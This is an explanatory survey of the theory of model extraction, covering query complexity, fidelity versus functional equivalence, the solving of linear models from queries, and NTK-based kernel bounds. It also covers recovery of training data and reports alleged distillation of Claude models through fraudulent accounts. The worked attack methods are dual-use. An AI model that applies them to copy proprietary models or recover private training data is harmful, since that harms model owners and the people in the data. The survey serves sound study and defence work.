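# Theoretical Analyses of Model Extraction Attacks on Neural Networks

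## What is model extraction, and what must a theory of it specify?

Model extraction, or model stealing, is copying a trained machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing inside it. Usually, a company has trained a neural network, keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own servers, and sells access to the model's predictions. A customer submits an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and receives a prediction. Each prediction reveals a little about the weights, and a customer who collects enough predictions may be able to build a model that behaves much like the original.

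The victim model is the trained network under attack. A query is one input sent to the victim, together with the answer it returns. The attacker uses the queries to train or reconstruct a copy, called the surrogate model. Many papers call the victim the "oracle" or "target" and the surrogate the "substitute". The attacker usually has a query budget, because the interface charges for answers and a large number of requests attracts attention. The query complexity is the number of queries needed to reach a stated quality of copy, and much of the theory is about bounding it.

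Attackers copy models for several reasons. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an early study of attacks on commercial prediction services, describes customers who want to stop paying per prediction, attackers who want to learn about private training data, and spammers who want to study a filter before evading it. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) sorts such motives into theft, which requires a copy that performs the task well, and reconnaissance, which requires one that reproduces the victim model's particular mistakes.

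Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models and improve their own. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers routinely do it with models they own. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, made a similar accusation against Chinese companies in a joint advisory. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as common practice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A month later Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested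 by around 90 to 99%. The dispute is over capabilities such as coding and tool use, which can be acquired without recovering any of a model's weights, so "copying" needs a more careful definition.

### Three meanings of a good copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguished three goals of model extraction in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), and later work such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) uses the same distinction. Here f denotes the victim model and g the surrogate.

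- Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which g predicts the true class. The victim's own opinion does not enter.
- Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which f and g predict the same class, right or wrong. One minus fidelity is the fidelity gap, the probability that the two models disagree.
- Functional equivalence holds when g(x) = f(x) for every input x in a stated domain.

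A toy example shows how the three differ. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and its true class is "high" when it exceeds 0.5. The victim has learned the wrong threshold, 0.7. The test distribution consists of ten equally likely inputs: 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. The victim therefore misclassifies 0.55 and 0.65. We can compare two surrogates of this victim.

| Model | Threshold | Task accuracy | Fidelity | Equivalent to the victim on [0, 1]? |
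|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.70 | 80% | | |
| Surrogate A | 0.50 | 100% | 80% | No |
| Surrogate B | 0.72 | 80% | 100% | No: they disagree at 0.71 |

A thief would prefer A, which outperforms the victim, and a scout would prefer B, which has perfect fidelity on the ten test inputs. Neither is functionally equivalent to the victim. B disagrees with the victim on inputs between 0.70 and 0.72, but none of the test inputs falls in that range.

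The victim and surrogate agree on every input that both classify correctly, so the rate at which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs with 4,000 queries. The victim was right on 97.36% of test images and the surrogate on 97.07%, so fidelity had to be at least 94.4%; they measured 97.61%. High fidelity to a very accurate victim is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has reproduced anything specific to that victim. Comparing the two models on the inputs that the victim gets wrong is more informative.

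Functional equivalence is weaker than possession of the original weights, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, 3·max(0, 2x) equals max(0, 6x) for every x. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights, also preserves the function. Queries cannot distinguish these networks, so an attacker with only query access can at best recover some member of the victim's equivalence class.

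Computers also round numbers, so exact equality is an awkward standard. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, introduced a version with two tolerances. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if, for an input drawn from S, the probability that their outputs differ by more than ε is at most δ.

### The choices behind every result

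An analysis must specify the attack's conditions as well as its goal. A statement such as "this network takes a million queries to copy" is meaningless without those conditions.

A theory of model extraction must first specify what the model's answers contain. They can range from the score or probability of every class (full output) to only the winning class (label-only). Jagielski and colleagues also list intermediate levels, such as the winning class with its confidence, or the scores of the top few classes. The most informative answers in this range are logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only labels needed up to 100 times as many queries as those using confidence values. The theory must also specify how precise the answers are. Carlini and colleagues assume answers computed in 64-bit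 arithmetic, which is far more precise than a percentage shown on a screen.

An analysis must also specify how the attacker picks inputs. The attacker may draw them at random and submit them in one batch, or choose each one after seeing the previous answers. A proof that random queries suffice to copy a model also covers adaptive attackers, who can choose inputs without using the earlier answers, but a proof that random queries fail does not, because adaptive queries might still succeed. The source of the inputs matters for similar reasons. Attackers may have data much like the victim's training data, only unrelated images, or no data at all, in which case they must generate inputs themselves. Carlini and colleagues let the attacker submit any point of the input space, including points that don't resemble natural images.

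A theory must also specify what the attacker knows beforehand. This may include the architecture (the number of layers and their widths), the training inputs, or the initial weights, the usually random values from which training began. An attacker usually wouldn't know the initial weights of a network trained privately from scratch, but could download them if the victim's owner started from a publicly released model. Several of the theorems on wide networks depend on knowing the initial weights.

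Finally, an analysis must specify how it measures success. If it uses fidelity, it must also specify the distribution of inputs, because fidelity depends on it. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They repeatedly extracted copies from the same labelled queries, varying the random seeds that set the initial weights and the order of the training data. With different seeds, agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images but only 60.2% on inputs of uniform random noise. Fixing both seeds to the victim's raised these figures to just 93.7% and 65.7%; tiny irregularities in the graphics processors' arithmetic caused the remaining disagreement. The researchers concluded that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not get past roughly 93.4%. That limit is specific to this dataset and training recipe, and they reported a higher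 figure for images of house numbers. More generally, the drop on random noise shows that a copy can agree closely with the victim on the inputs someone tested and much less on others.

Authors often leave these conditions unstated. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small minority explicitly defined what the attacker knew and could do. They mostly had to infer the conditions from the experiments, and concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared. A theorem has to include its assumptions, but a reader still has to check whether a real attacker satisfies them.

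### The simplest case: a linear model

For a linear model the whole problem fits in a few lines. Suppose the victim takes d numbers and returns

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where the weights w and the bias b are secret. The attacker knows the form of the model and receives exact answers. Every query then gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. For d = 2, the attacker can ask about the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1):

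b = f(0, 0)

w₁ + b = f(1, 0)

w₂ + b = f(0, 1)

If the answers are 1, 3 and 0, then b = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The surrogate 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 matches the victim on the entire plane, so the attacker has achieved functional equivalence with three queries. Two queries would not have been enough, because w₂ could still be anything after the first two answers.

The three points must not lie on one line. If the attacker had asked about (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the answers would have been 1, 2 and 3, and the third follows from the other two. The attacker would have learned only the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂ = 1, and not their individual values. In d dimensions, the d + 1 vectors (x, 1), each an input with a 1 appended, must be linearly independent. Inputs drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian satisfy this condition with probability one, so the attacker can send all the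 queries at once, without adapting later ones to earlier answers.

Logistic regression, a standard model for two-class problems, reduces to the same calculation. It computes t = w·x + b and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The attacker undoes the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The right-hand side is again linear, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough. With the weights above, the victim would return a probability of about 0.9526 for the input (1, 0), and the formula converts that back to 3.

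Tramèr and colleagues carried out this attack in 2016 on logistic models they had trained as stand-ins for proprietary ones. On every two-class dataset they tried, the surrogate predicted the same class as the victim on all test inputs and all uniformly drawn inputs. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which cost less than ten US cents at Google's prices at the time. It needs d + 1 answers from the victim, regardless of the size of the training set.

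The result depends heavily on the conditions. If the probability is rounded to two decimals, 0.9526 becomes 0.95, and the attacker computes 2.94 instead of 3. At an input where t = 10, the rounded probability is 1.00, and the formula gives no finite value. If the model returns only labels, each answer reveals only the sign of w·x + b. The attacker then has to search for the boundary between the classes point by point, and cannot recover the overall scale, because doubling all the weights and the bias leaves every label unchanged.

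Even with full-output answers, a hidden layer makes the equations nonlinear, and the numerical search for a solution can settle on a wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues applied the same equation-solving approach to a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters. They had no formula for how many queries such a network would need, so they tried a range of query counts. With 1,112 queries, the surrogate agreed with the victim on 98.17% of test inputs and 94.32% of uniformly drawn ones. With 11,125 queries, both figures exceeded 99.9%.

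Theorists have since approached that missing formula in three ways. Linearised theories replace a very wide network with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their initial values. Copying then becomes a linear problem again, governed by the neural tangent kernel, which measures similarity between inputs. Statistical theories treat the surrogate as the product of a learning algorithm and derive how many queries are needed to bring the fidelity gap below a chosen level, whether or not the surrogate's weights resemble the victim's. Exact theories use the fact that a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and solve for the weights from the places where its slope changes.

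## How does linearising a wide network simplify the copying problem?

A neural network's output isn't linear in its weights, because the weights of one layer multiply the results of another. But when training moves the weights only slightly from their initial values, the output is almost linear in that movement, and the first-order Taylor expansion is a good approximation:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x)·Δ.

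Here f₀(x) is the network's output before training, and the weight change Δ is the trained weights minus the initial weights. The gradient φ(x) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output at x changes with that weight, measured at the initial weights. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in Δ but usually not in x, because φ(x) can be nonlinear in x, so the boundaries between classes can still be curved.

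The two-weight network f(x) = a·w·x shows what the expansion leaves out. Suppose a and w both start at 1, so the gradient with respect to the weights at input x is (x, x). If training raises both weights to 1.1, the true output is 1.21x and the linearised output is x + 0.1x + 0.1x = 1.2x. The missing 0.01x is the product of the two weight changes, multiplied by x.

### Why width makes the expansion accurate

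In a wide network many weights share the work, so each can move less. Consider a toy network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_m w_m)·x / √m,

whose weights all start at +1 or −1 at random. Take a positive input x and move every weight by c/√m in whichever direction raises the output. To first order the output rises by 2cx, whatever the width. The products that the expansion ignores add up to at most c²x/√m. With c = 0.5 and x = 1, the output rises by 1. A network of 100 units achieves this by moving each weight by 0.05, and the expansion is off by at most 0.025. With 10,000 units each weight moves by 0.005 and the error is at most 0.0025. The length of the whole weight change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the same in both networks, about 0.71, because more weights make smaller moves.

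The general theory rests on a function that compares the gradients at two inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave it its name and studied it for fully connected networks. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is

k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

The kernel φ(x)·φ(x′) measures how much training at one input affects the output at another. To raise the output at x′, gradient descent moves the weights along φ(x′), which changes the output at x in proportion to the kernel. If the kernel is zero for a pair of inputs, training on one does not change the output at the other.

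In an ordinary network, the gradients change with the weights, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel of a randomly initialised network approaches a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. This function depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. Their proof for the training phase requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, although they thought this assumption was probably just for convenience in the proof.

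Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, bounded the difference between a wide network and its linearised version during training. They assumed that all hidden layers have width m, that the network is trained with squared loss and a learning rate below a certain threshold, and that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the training data is positive. Under these assumptions, with probability close to 1 over the random initial weights, the two networks' outputs on inputs of length at most 1 differ by an amount of order 1/√m throughout training. At infinite width the outputs coincide. How closely networks of practical width match their linearised versions has to be tested empirically.

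### The surrogate learns a projection

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, applied this theory to model extraction. They assumed "for simple analysis" that the victim and surrogate start from the same weights. Both models therefore have the same f₀ and the same gradients, so the attacker lacks only the victim's weight change, Δᵥ.

Suppose the attacker sends n queries x₁, …, xₙ and receives the exact output each time. For simplicity, let the network have a single output, such as the logit of a two-class model. The attacker can compute f₀(xᵢ) from the known initial weights and subtract it from the answer:

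yᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ) = φ(xᵢ)·Δᵥ.

These are n linear equations, one for each query, in the p unknown entries of Δᵥ. A wide network usually has far more weights than the attacker has queries, so infinitely many weight changes satisfy them all. Gradient descent reaches one of these solutions, which we can calculate.

The surrogate starts with a weight change of zero and minimises the squared loss

L(Δ) = ½ Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ)·Δ − yᵢ)².

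The gradient of this loss with respect to Δ is Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ)·Δ − yᵢ) φ(xᵢ), a weighted sum of the φ(xᵢ). Every training step therefore adds a linear combination of the gradients at the queried inputs, so the surrogate's weight change stays in their span, the set of all such combinations.

The loss is convex, and its minimum is zero because Δᵥ fits every answer. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to a weight change Δₛ that also fits every answer, so φ(xᵢ)·Δₛ = φ(xᵢ)·Δᵥ for each query. The difference Δᵥ − Δₛ is then perpendicular to every φ(xᵢ), and so to their span. Since Δₛ lies in that span, it is the orthogonal projection of Δᵥ onto the span. It is the closest weight change to the victim's that the surrogate could have reached from these queries.

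In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) proved this for linear two-class models, where the gradient φ(x) is the input x. They studied distillation, where the teacher corresponds to the victim and the student to the surrogate. Their student trains on the teacher's probabilities with cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, instead of squared loss. The argument is nearly the same because the updates still lie in the span of the inputs, and each probability corresponds to exactly one logit, so a student that matches the probabilities also matches the logits. In *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, Ji and Zhu (2020) extended the result to linearised networks.

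The attacker can compute the projection without handling the p weights. Let Θ be the kernel matrix, the n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Writing Δₛ as α₁φ(x₁) + … + αₙφ(xₙ) turns the conditions on the answers into Θα = y. If no gradient is a combination of the others, Θ has an inverse and α = Θ⁻¹y. The surrogate's output at any new input is then

f₀(x) + α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ).

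Because Δₛ and the remainder are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem splits the victim's squared weight change into a captured part and a missed part:

|Δᵥ|² = |Δₛ|² + |Δᵥ − Δₛ|².

The attacker can calculate the captured part, which equals yᵀΘ⁻¹y, but does not know the missed part, because it depends on the full length of Δᵥ.

The captured part is also the square of a kernel norm. For a linearised network, the kernel norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight change that produces it. Many weight changes can produce the same outputs on a set of inputs, because any component perpendicular to all the gradients at those inputs has no effect on the outputs. The shortest change has no such component. The surrogate adds to f₀ the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that fit the answers. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) recounts that statisticians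 also arrive at this function, as the average prediction of a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) after conditioning on the answers.

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the kernel norm to the training objective, so the surrogate no longer fits the answers exactly. Suppose there is one query, with k(x₁, x₁) = 2 and y₁ = 3. Without the penalty, α is 3/2 and the surrogate reproduces the 3. With a penalty of half the squared norm, α falls to 3/(2 + 1) = 1 and the surrogate's output changes by only 2. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the projection.

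### A network with three weights

Three inputs to a linearised network with three weights are enough to see the projection at work. Their gradients are

A: (1, 1, 0), B: (0, 1, 1), C: (1, 0, 0),

and the victim's weight change is (2, 1, 0), with squared length 5. Training has therefore changed the victim's output by 3 at A, by 1 at B and by 2 at C.

An attacker who queries only A learns that the first two entries of the weight change add up to 3. Gradient descent splits the 3 evenly between them, which gives (3/2, 3/2, 0). This recovers 4.5 of the weight change's squared length of 5.

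Querying B as well gives the kernel matrix Θ = [2 1; 1 2] and the answers y = (3, 1). Solving Θα = y gives α = (5/3, −1/3), so the surrogate's weight change is

(5/3)·(1, 1, 0) − (1/3)·(0, 1, 1) = (5/3, 4/3, −1/3).

The captured part is now 3·(5/3) + 1·(−1/3) = 14/3, and the missed part is 1/3. With a third query, at C, the gradients span the whole space and the surrogate copies the victim exactly.

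| Queries | Surrogate's weight change | Captured | Missed | Output change at A | at B | at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3/2, 3/2, 0) | 9/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| A, B | (5/3, 4/3, −1/3) | 14/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| A, B, C | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After two queries the surrogate is still wrong at C, where training has changed its output by 5/3 and the victim's by 2. Whether this error affects fidelity depends on the untrained network, f₀. If f₀ outputs 0 at C, both models give a positive logit and predict the same class. If it outputs −1.8, the victim's logit is 0.2 and the surrogate's is about −0.13, so they predict different classes.

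The error at an unqueried input x is the inner product of the missed part of the weight change and the part of φ(x) that lies outside the span, so it is at most the product of their lengths. At C, after queries A and B, both lengths are √(1/3), and the bound of 1/3 equals the error in the table. The attacker can compute the part of φ(x) outside the span before querying the victim, because it depends only on the inputs. *Asymptotic Bounds for Smoothness Parameter Estimates in Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2022) calls the squared length of this part the squared worst-case error, and it equals the variance of the Gaussian process's prediction at x. An attacker could use it to find inputs where the copy might still be badly wrong.

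### Why independent gradients matter more than queries

A query helps only if its gradient points somewhere new. Asking about A twice produces the same equation twice. The same happens with a new input whose gradient is a combination of old ones. If D has the gradient (1, 2, 1), which is the sum of the gradients at A and B, the victim's answer there must be 3 + 1 = 4. An attacker who has queried A and B already knows this, and the surrogate already gets it right. A thousand such queries would leave the missed part at 1/3. To be sure of copying any victim whatsoever, the attacker needs as many independent gradients as the network has weights. (A network with K class scores supplies up to K independent gradients per query, one for each score.)

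For the linear models that Phuong and Lampert studied, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly from d random queries, where d is the number of values in each input, and further queries do not improve the copy.

Jacot and colleagues proved that, for inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel of an increasingly wide network is positive-definite when the network has at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function. Distinct inputs then have linearly independent gradients, so each new query provides new information. However, the gradients from a finite number of queries cannot span an infinite-dimensional space, so an attacker cannot recover all of the weight change for an arbitrary victim.

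But a trained victim's weights also started at the shared initial values and moved by gradient descent, so its weight change Δᵥ is a combination of the gradients at its own training inputs rather than an arbitrary vector. If the victim trained on N inputs, an attacker who queries those same inputs has gradients whose span contains Δᵥ, and can copy the linearised network exactly, however many weights it has. In the three-weight example, the victim's weight change (2, 1, 0) is the sum of the gradients at A and C, as if the victim had trained on those two inputs. Querying A and C therefore gives a perfect copy. Querying A and B, whose gradients are also independent, misses a component of the weight change with squared length 1/3, out of a total squared length of 5.

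Actual networks fall short of this ideal. In the clothing-image experiment, tiny differences in arithmetic made a copy diverge from the victim even when both used the same random seeds. Linearised training is much less sensitive to such differences because its loss is convex, so small disturbances do not lead it to a different solution.

Even independent gradients can be too similar to be useful when the answers are imperfect. Suppose the attacker queries A and a very similar input with gradient (1, 1, 0.01). The two gradients are independent, and with exact answers, the difference between the answers reveals the third entry of the projected weight change. Both answers are 3, so the entry is 0. If the second answer arrives as 3.01, the attacker infers an entry of 1 instead, so an error of 0.01 in the answer becomes an error of 1 in the surrogate. In such cases Θ has an inverse but also has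 an eigenvalue close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any rounding or noise. With imperfect answers, the attacker can therefore rely only on directions in which the queried gradients differ appreciably.

Attackers can track the captured part as it grows, but they can't measure the missed part. The captured part's length never falls as queries accumulate and never exceeds |Δᵥ|, so it must eventually level off. Ji and Zhu used this to define a score called data inefficiency, which is the exponent a when the length of the learned weight change grows like nᵃ. For smooth, noise-free targets, the score fell as n increased. When they flipped the target's sign at random, the score stayed at about 0.8 and the length showed no sign of levelling off. However, a plateau is only weak evidence that the copy is complete. In the three-weight example, the second query raises the captured part only from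 4.5 to 4.67, and the surrogate is still wrong at C.

### From close weights to equal predictions

Phuong and Lampert also asked how often a student with too few queries disagrees with its teacher. Their proof uses the angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors, which never grows when the student receives more data. In the three-weight example, it falls from about 18.4 degrees after one query to 15.0 after two and 0 after three.

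They say this shows that extra data can never harm the student's agreement with the teacher. But the lemma concerns only the angle, and individual predictions can get worse. For example, if f₀ is zero, as in their setting, the victim outputs 2 on an input with gradient (1, 0, 6). After query A, the surrogate outputs 3/2, which has the correct sign. After queries A and B, it outputs 5/3 − 2 = −1/3, so it predicts the wrong class even though its weights as a whole are closer to the victim's.

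Their bound on the fidelity gap works with probabilities instead. Let p(θ) be the probability that a random input makes an angle of at least θ with the teacher's weight vector, ignoring the sign so that all angles lie between 0 and 90 degrees. For any angle β that we care to choose, and fewer than d queries, the expected fidelity gap is at most

p(β) + p(90° − β)ⁿ.

A test input is easy if its angle to the teacher is below β, and a query is good if its angle to the teacher is below 90° − β. A single good query brings the student within 90° − β of the teacher, since further queries cannot increase the angle. The student is then less than 90° from every easy positive input, so it gives that input the right sign. The same argument applies to negative inputs. The student can therefore make a mistake only if the test input is not easy, which has probability p(β), or if none of the n queries is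 good, which has probability p(90° − β)ⁿ.

If the angles are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, for instance, choosing β = 80° gives a bound of about 21% after 20 queries, even when the inputs have thousands of dimensions. If no data fall in a wedge around the class boundary, the bound can shrink exponentially with the number of queries.

But gradients in wide networks don't spread out like this. In very high dimensions two vectors are typically almost perpendicular, and Ji and Zhu found that the gradients of ReLU networks are nearly perpendicular to the direction the surrogate has to learn. For these networks p(θ) equals 1 until θ is close to 90 degrees, so one of the two terms is always 1 and the bound is useless. Ji and Zhu replaced the bound with one that uses the actual angle between the two weight changes after n queries, each measured from the weight change that would make the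 network output zero everywhere. The new bound can be informative when n is large, but they acknowledged that it remains loose for small samples. It also requires knowing or estimating the victim's weight change, so it is more useful for analysis than for attackers.

An experiment by Phuong and Lampert shows how much the projection depends on where training starts. They trained a logistic model to distinguish 784-pixel images of handwritten zeros and ones, and distilled it into a linear student with 100 queries. They then added random vectors, perpendicular to all 100 inputs, to the student's weights. Every model still fitted the 100 answers perfectly, but models with larger added vectors tended to disagree more with the teacher on test images. Gradient descent cannot remove such a perpendicular component, which is one reason a surrogate with different initial weights needs its own analysis.

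### What answers reveal about the training data

Subtracting f₀ from a linearised victim trained from known initial weights leaves a kernel predictor, which is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who knows the kernel can use this form to recover the training inputs. The attacker guesses n inputs and their coefficients, with n at least the true number of training inputs, and adjusts both until the resulting predictor matches the victim's answers. If each input has d numbers, more than n(d + 2) random queries are enough, with probability one, for any exact match to equal the victim everywhere and to contain every training input with a nonzero coefficient. The theorem covers a broad class of kernels, including the NTK, and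 the query count does not depend on the number of weights, which may be infinite. A surrogate trained by gradient descent on the same answers would in general recover only a projection of the victim, because its kernel functions stay centred on the queries. Finding an exact match is difficult because the search over inputs is no longer a linear problem, and the theorem does not guarantee that the search will succeed. When Barzilai and colleagues attacked predictors trained on 500 small colour photographs, they counted 81.2% of the images as reconstructed for the Laplace kernel, a simple function of the distance between inputs. For the NTK, they counted only 23.2%, or 4.6% if they required a close visual match.

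## What do the kernel bounds on extraction prove?

The surrogate of a linearised victim reproduces the victim's answers to the queries and recovers the part of the victim's weight change that lies in the span of the queried gradients. Kernel bounds limit how often such a surrogate can disagree with the victim on new inputs. Researchers first developed these bounds for distillation, and Zhang and colleagues adapted them to model extraction and derived a score from them that ranks networks by how easily attackers can copy them.

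### Bounding disagreement by angle and by norm

The bound of Ji and Zhu uses the angle ᾱ between the victim's and the surrogate's weight changes. Suppose for simplicity that the untrained network outputs zero everywhere, and let p(θ) again be the probability that the gradient at a random input makes an angle of at least θ with the victim's weight change. The fidelity gap is then at most

p(90° − ᾱ).

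If a gradient lies within 90° − ᾱ of the victim's weight change, it lies within 90° of the surrogate's, so both models give that input the same sign. The angle itself depends on how much of the weight change the surrogate has captured:

cos ᾱ = |Δₛ| / |Δᵥ|.

An attacker can calculate |Δₛ| but not |Δᵥ|, so Ji and Zhu also studied how fast |Δₛ| grows. Their data inefficiency score, the exponent a when |Δₛ| grows like nᵃ, was higher for target functions with more bumps. The score also depended on the kind of answer, staying at about 0.5 when students were trained on the correct classes instead of the teacher's probabilities. Because Ji and Zhu assumed a teacher that makes no mistakes, this is equivalent to an attack that receives only labels.

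Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, derived a bound that does not require the victim's full weight change. It uses only the captured part,

Q = yᵀΘ⁻¹y = |Δₛ|²,

where y lists the changes that training made to the victim's outputs at the queries, and Θ is the kernel matrix. They call Q the supervision complexity. It is small when the changes in y are small, or when inputs with similar gradients have similar changes. For queries A and B in the three-weight example, Θ = [2 1; 1 2]. If training raises both outputs by 1, Q is 2/3. If it raises one output by 1 and lowers the other by 1, Q is 2, because the weights have to move further to separate two inputs whose gradients overlap.

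Their student minimises the average loss on the queries plus a penalty proportional to the squared kernel norm. The exact fit has zero loss and a squared norm of Q. A function with a larger norm would have a larger penalty and no lower loss, so the student's squared norm is at most Q.

A function with a small norm has little ability to fit meaningless data, and the Rademacher complexity measures this ability. Give each query a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, and look for the function of norm at most M whose outputs best match the signs. A linearised network changes its output at xᵢ by φ(xᵢ)·Δ, so the best match comes from a weight change of length M that points along the signed sum of the gradients. Its average match is

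(M/n)·|σ₁φ(x₁) + … + σₙφ(xₙ)|.

The average length of this sum over the random signs is at most √Tr(Θ), where the trace Tr(Θ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Θ. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most M√Tr(Θ)/n, which is proportional to the norm M, not its square.

For a two-class victim, the theorem of Harutyunyan and colleagues then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of queries, the fidelity gap is at most

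(margin loss on the queries) + (2√Q + 2)·√Tr(Θ)/(γn) + 3√(ln(2M₀/δ)/(2n)).

The margin loss counts 1 for each query on which the models disagree, and a fraction of 1 for each query on which they agree but the surrogate's output is smaller than a threshold γ. M₀ is a whole number that has little effect on the bound because it appears only inside a logarithm.

The trace is roughly proportional to n and √Q grows like nᵃ, where a is Ji and Zhu's exponent, so the middle term varies as n^(a − ½) and shrinks with more queries only when a is below ½. This eventually happens when a smooth victim returns its full output, but with label-only answers a stays near 0.5 and the bound stops improving. The copy may still get better in that case. When Ji and Zhu mixed correct classes into the student's training, disagreement kept falling as n grew, only more slowly.

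### The theorems about extraction

Zhang and colleagues wanted to assess a network without knowing which attack it would face, so they gave their attacker the combined abilities of all existing attackers who have only query access. This attacker knows the architecture, the initial weights and every training input, but not the inputs' true classes. It can make unlimited queries, and each answer gives the probability of every class. The attacker queries all N training inputs and trains a surrogate on the answers. Zhang and colleagues consider this close to the best possible attack.

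They assume that both networks are wide and linearise them around the same initial weights. Let Δfᵥ and Δfₛ be the changes that training makes to the outputs of the victim and the surrogate. The surrogate's training then becomes the regularised problem from distillation, which is to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(Δfₛ(xᵢ), Δfᵥ(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)·‖Δfₛ‖².

The loss ℓ measures the mismatch at each query, ‖Δfₛ‖ is the kernel norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

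Their Theorem 4.1 covers victims with K classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it bounds the fidelity gap by

(share of queries with margin at most γ) + 4K·Q·√Tr(Θ)/(γN) + 3√(ln(2M₀/δ)/(2N)).

The margin at a query is the surrogate's score for the class the victim predicts, minus the surrogate's highest score for any other class. It is positive when the models agree, and large when the surrogate scores the victim's class well above the others. The first term therefore counts the queries on which the surrogate disagrees with the victim or agrees by only a small margin.

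The middle, complexity term accounts for surrogates that fit the queries but do not match the victim elsewhere. Raising the threshold γ shrinks this term but enlarges the first, because fewer queries clear the threshold.

The last term accounts for the possibility that the queries are unrepresentative. M₀ is γ√N/(4K√κ) rounded up, and κ is the largest value of k(x, x). With 50,000 queries, δ = 0.05 and M₀ = 1, the term is about 1.8 percentage points.

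Theorem 4.2 bounds the surrogate's error rate by the victim's error rate plus the fidelity gap, because whenever the surrogate misclassifies an input, either the victim misclassifies it too or the two models disagree. The theorem holds for any two classifiers, with no assumptions about kernels or network width. In the house-number experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the bound is 5.03%, and the surrogate's measured error rate was 2.93%.

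Zhang and colleagues consider the whole bound impractical for assessing a network, because it takes a lot of computation, assumes an unrealistic attacker and requires a careful choice of γ. They keep only Q, calculated over the victim's training inputs, and call it model recovery complexity (MRC). They take a low MRC to mean that a network is easy to copy.

### The missing square root

The complexity term in Theorem 4.1 contains an error. This finding does not come from a published critique, but readers can check it from two consecutive steps of the proof. The proof uses the fact that functions with norm at most M have a Rademacher complexity of at most M√Tr(Θ)/N. It correctly shows that a surrogate that fits every answer has ‖Δfₛ‖² = Q, so its norm is √Q, but the next step bounds M by Q. The conference version still contains this step and prints Q in the theorem. An older bound for two-layer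 networks, which Ji and Zhu quote in support of their analysis, contains √Q.

The error only loosens the bound if Q is above 1, but if Q is below 1, √Q is larger than Q, so the printed complexity term is too small. Zhang and colleagues report an MRC of 0.00353 for ResNet20, a small image classifier. The square root of that is about 0.059, 17 times as large.

The slip may go back to Harutyunyan and colleagues, whose theorem for more than two classes has Q + 1 where their two-class theorem has √Q + 1. The Rademacher argument requires a limit M fixed before seeing the queries, but Q depends on the queries, so they prove the bound for every whole number M from 1 to M₀ at once and then use √Q rounded up to a whole number. The rounded value never exceeds Q + 1, so their theorem's complexity term is still large enough without the root. Zhang and colleagues left out both the root and the 1.

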